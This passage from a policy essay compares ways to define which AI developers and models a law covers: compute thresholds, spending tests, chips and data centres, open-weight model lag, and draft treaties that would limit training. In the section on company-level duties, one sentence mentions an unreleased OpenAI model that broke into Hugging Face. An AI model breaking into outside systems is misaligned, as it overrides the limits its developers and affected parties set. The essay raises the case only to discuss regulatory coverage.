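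Part of their argument is that training compute is becoming hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law has to state whether the repeated work counts. A model might keep learning after release, so its training would never end. Or a developer might use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train a second model that stays under the threshold. Legislators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, so that the same model was covered in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to count a run's compute in a way that keeps it just below the threshold.

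Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve each drug separately, by contrast, because a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Duties on the company would also apply before it released a model, avoiding the doubt over whether the EU's Act covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

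They answer the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries by pointing to banking and labour law, which already have tests for treating related companies as one. They add that such a split would be obvious with so few firms involved. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from small developers, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules.

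They also expect a spending test to need revision much less often than a compute threshold. Anthropic's accounts make this doubtful. Its spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, not much slower than the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. At its latest rate, Anthropic would spend $1 billion in under ten days, though some of that goes to running models for customers rather than research. If smaller companies' budgets grow at a similar pace, a $1 billion test will not single out five to ten firms for long.

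A test in dollars does have the advantage that it doesn't get easier to meet as chips get cheaper. California's legislature included one in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and legislators added a requirement that the compute cost at least $100 million, to keep cheap models out as prices fell. By the estimates above, the two tests were almost identical in 2023. By December 2026, $100 million would have paid for about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model would have needed more compute to meet the dollar test than the FLOP test.

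After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy specialists for advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) objected both to general tests of company size and to using training compute alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a developer with few staff could produce a very influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had fairly few employees. A size test could miss all of them and catch a huge established company that was only experimenting with AI.

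This objection is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on advanced AI. A bank or carmaker with a small AI laboratory would not meet the test, but neither would a developer that built a powerful model for much less than $1 billion, which was the point of the DeepSeek example.

Bommasani and colleagues accepted the practical advantages of compute that Heim and Koessler describe. They objected that text, image and video models need very different amounts of it, that better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given result, and that it does not indicate how many people will use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. For safety rules, they saw more promise in testing what a model can do and measuring its effects after release, although experts did not yet agree on which tests to trust. A rule based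 on the number of users could not apply until after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know that number.

SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, followed the report's advice not to rely on compute alone. But its second test is total revenue, one of the general measures of company size that the report had warned about.

### Chips and data centres

Lawmakers could also choose the hardware as the regulated category. The table shows the main companies and countries at each stage.

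| Stage | Main companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Machines to make the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of those chips | Chiefly TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Chiefly Nvidia; also Google and Huawei | United States, China |
| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |
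| Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, mid-2025 | 12 developers | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have no developer on Epoch's list, but a rule on chip production would depend on their governments. France and Saudi Arabia would matter much less to such a rule than to a rule on models.

Ownership of chips is becoming more concentrated. The five owners in the table held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The gap between the two countries is likely to persist. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba planned to invest just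 over $53 billion in AI over three years.

The difference is also plain at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on each building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They inferred the electricity supply for the chips from how much heat the units could remove. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, had about fourteen times as much computing power.

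Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the computing power of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held it with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. One of China's largest sites in late 2026 was therefore roughly level with the world's largest two years earlier.

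Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train models above the thresholds in current laws. At 40 per cent of top speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days and one of 10²⁶ in about five weeks. Colossus 2 would need less than three days for the larger run. China's shortage of chips limits how many such runs its developers can make and how far they can exceed the thresholds, but it does not prevent them from exceeding the thresholds.

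A rule on large data centres would have some of the same problems as a compute threshold. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a fixed limit on the size of a site would soon cover many more sites. The company training a model does not always own the site. Epoch lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A developer can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google did with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A regulator would therefore need site owners to report who was using their chips and for what.

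Chips are easier to control because so few companies make them. The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022, without needing China's agreement. In January 2025 it announced caps on chip exports to most other countries, but later withdrew them. Like the Washington treaty's export rules, these controls limit what a country can obtain, but they do not require its developers to test their models or report accidents.

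China is also learning to make its own AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

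## How much can developers do with training runs below the thresholds?

In December 2024, despite a shortage of chips, China's DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that did better than OpenAI's GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, DeepSeek-V3 has 133 points and GPT-4 has 126.

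A model like this is the closest thing AI has to the submarine, since it costs far less than regulated models and still matters. The likeness is imperfect because a submarine could do things no battleship could, such as approach unseen, while a small model mostly does what a larger one did earlier. How much a threshold misses therefore depends on the length of that delay and on whether the older abilities are still dangerous when they spread.

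### How capability spreads to smaller runs

DeepSeek-V3 took relatively little compute to train, partly because of its design. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks that sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count in the usual formula for training compute. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about eighteen times as much.

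Developers make many such improvements, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates their combined effect. It places models on a common scale of capability and finds that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b

*b* stands for everything other than compute, such as better algorithms and data. Among leading models, it rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. For models with the best methods of their time, the estimated fall is about ninefold a year, with a range from three to forty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

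The table converts these rates into delays. The last column starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 26 months |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 21 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 11 months |

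Small runs may gain less than these averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes help more as runs get larger. Developers were also increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so some of what looked like steady invention may have been an effect of scale. The evidence is partly extrapolated, but it is a good reason not to apply a sixfold rate to a university's small model.

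Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its next generation of models, describes distillation within one company. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write its own answers and adjusted that model's predictions towards those of the specialists. Distillation can also transfer abilities between companies' models, which the first version of New York's law tried to cover. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while using little compute themselves.

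A third method is to let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, took about a quarter as much training compute as the larger V4-Pro, but it gets similar results on reasoning tests when allowed to reason for longer. It still does worse on factual questions and on the hardest multi-step tasks. Longer reasoning also makes each answer more expensive, so a developer that saves on training may have to spend more on chips later, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that spending.

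### Open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the best open-weight models stayed below the EU's threshold until 2026. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, their developers made rapid progress in the later stages of training and in the computation models do when used, but barely increased the size of their models. The figures below for Kimi K2, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash cover only the main training run and come from applying the formula to their developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

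| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 2026 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% |

V4-Pro's main training run falls just below the threshold. The EU also counts later training, and another 3 per cent of compute would put the model over.

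V4.1-Flash, released a few months later, shows how quickly the compute requirement can fall. DeepSeek reports that, before later training, the model was about as good as V4-Pro at reasoning, coding and general knowledge, with less than half the compute. The company says the finished model matches leading closed models on most tests, but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge and is clearly behind overall in handling images.

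Moonshot, another Chinese company, went in the opposite direction in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Training a model of that size passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek had trained its recent models on between 32 and 45 trillion, so K3 is very probably above the EU's threshold. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach California's.

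The extra scale brought K3 close to the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave K3 57.1 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, while the next-best open-weight model scored 51.1. Developers of both open-weight and closed models have since released newer ones. Three of the newer open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, have no comparable compute estimates.

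Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In its study of early 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The table adds more recent results from Epoch's *Open-weight models* and a finding by the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, that Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

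| Published | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

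The true gap is probably longer than the general figures. Developers can tune models for tests whose questions are public, and open-weight developers seem to do so more. *How far behind are open models* compares seventeen tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, which the comparisons leave out.

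These figures measure the lag of open-weight models, which is only a rough guide to the lag of models below a threshold. For the EU's threshold, the two lags were nearly the same until 2026 because most leading open-weight models were below it. They diverged with Kimi K3, an open-weight model above the threshold. For California's threshold, the open-weight lag may overstate the lag of models below it, since some closed models are also below 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

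### Does a threshold buy time?

Even if all this is true, defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that new dangers appear first in the largest runs. A regulator that examines those runs would learn of a danger before it reached models trained with less compute, and could prepare in the meantime. Heim and Koessler expect better methods to weaken a fixed threshold gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust it.

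The evidence supports part of this argument. Closed models have led in every comparison above, including the ones on cyber capabilities. Small models are also weakest in specialised knowledge, which is probably what someone trying to make a biological weapon would most need. The danger that New York's law is mainly aimed at may therefore spread more slowly than skill at coding or mathematics.

However, the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147, although Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute. By those estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 and missed the more capable GPT-5. Both estimates are speculative, but even if they were wrong by a factor of five, the EU's threshold would have covered both models. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with little more than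 a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. That reduction is much larger than a sixfold yearly rate would predict, which suggests that Grok 4's training was inefficient or that Kimi K2.5's test scores overstate its ability.

A lag of four to ten months gives a developer time to test a new model for dangerous abilities, and software companies time to repair the weaknesses it finds, before an open-weight model has the same abilities. It is too short for legislation. The EU took 32 months from agreeing its AI Act to gaining the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By the time a legislature responded to a danger in a closed model, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability, and no government could recall the copies. Epoch has also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier.

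An older model can still do harm after a better one appears because, unlike an old battleship, it does not have to fight newer ones. If it can find a weakness in a program, it can still do so until someone repairs the program. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. An earlier model in the series took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, though GLM-5.3 may have taken much more.

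A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore still works reasonably well as an early warning, provided that regulators act within months on what they learn. It does little to control an ability once models trained with less compute have it.

### The case for independence

France defended submarines as a way to protect its independence without a large battle fleet, and some researchers make a similar case for models below the thresholds. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) ask whether Brazil and Mexico could each train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. They want a "strategically sufficient" model that is good enough for schools, courts and public offices, and that a government could inspect and adapt to local languages and laws. They do not expect either country to compete with the leading companies.

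The estimated cost is $8–14 million with Nvidia's H100 chips and $19–32 million with the older A100s. Nearly all of it goes on buying chips, and a government with fewer chips could train for longer. Both estimates fall below the $52 million ceiling used for comparison, which is based on one year's investment in a Mexican public internet programme.

The estimates are rough. Malagon and colleagues say they include Brazil's 16 per cent import duty, but their totals for the two countries are almost identical. They also assume the chips run at 55 per cent of their top speed in a fast, low-precision format. At 40 per cent of the top speed in the standard format, a 90-day run would need nearly 1,000 H100s, costing about $42 million at their prices. Staff, data and failed experiments would add more, but either government could probably afford it and would still own the chips afterwards.

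Companies that release open-weight models put more weight on access and price. Moonshot AI says it published K3's parameters to make "frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek presents its model as a fast and affordable assistant for a broad range of users. Open models are not always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025, did not price K3 as a cheap substitute for closed models. K3's main advantage for a foreign government is that the government can run the model on its own computers and Moonshot cannot later withdraw it.

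These arguments resemble France's. A country that cannot match the leaders looks for a cheaper alternative to relying on them, and it will resist a rule that takes that alternative away. The French government defended Mistral on similar grounds in 2023. But French submarines could threaten a stronger navy's trade, while a Brazilian model for schools and courts would threaten nobody. France could also build submarines in its own yards. Brazil and Mexico would depend on imported chips, and a country that downloads Kimi K3 still depends on Moonshot for the next version. Such models make a country less dependent on any one supplier, but the French navy wanted more independence than that.

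### Which way should the threshold move?

Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper to keep the number of regulated developers small, but lower it as methods improve to keep covering models with the same abilities. The EU agreed its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen sixfold a year since then, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that time now takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. If it has fallen threefold a year, it takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold anywhere in that range would cover hundreds of models.

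Heim and Koessler would lower a threshold if smaller runs became dangerous, but raise it if the models it covered proved safe or if society became better at defending itself. A threshold that covers models like GPT-4 is a good candidate for raising, since several years of use have given little reason to treat models of that ability as a catastrophic danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for changing what the threshold measures as well as the number. *The Closing Window* warns that lowering the threshold cannot work forever. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably could not rely on compute at all.

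### Treaty proposals with lower thresholds

Some proposed treaties would set limits on training instead of requiring tests and reports. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the thresholds in four of them:

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not stated |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
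| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Its researchers believe that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft, which would ban any training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

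The draft treaty sets a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because its drafters expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. The draft also restricts research into better methods. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so without these restrictions inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. They cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

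Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, compared with 33 above 10²⁵ on Epoch's list. At the same ratio of nearly three models per developer, the lower threshold would have covered about 18 to 36 developers. That number has probably grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, more than twice the mid-2025 count. If the number of developers has kept growing more slowly than the number of models, 30 to 60 developers may now have models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

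The number of countries with such developers would grow more slowly. By mid-2025, four developers in Epoch's index had models above 10²⁴ FLOP but were missing from its list of those above 10²⁵. All four (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI) are Chinese. A reasonable guess is that the ban would directly affect developers in five to ten countries, compared with four for the EU's threshold in mid-2025.

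The requirement for approval would apply much more widely. At the prices estimated for December 2026, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $400,000 and one of 10²² about $4,000. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete the smaller run in about a week. Many universities and medium-sized companies can afford that. The draft's rule on chips would also apply to every supercomputer. Dozens of governments would have to declare and open sites on their territory.

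The draft gives the United States and China more say than other governments. They would start as the only members of its executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would be offered security and access to computing for permitted uses. Those that refused would be denied chips and might face sanctions. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could go further to disrupt that work.

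Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government is yet willing to agree to such a halt.
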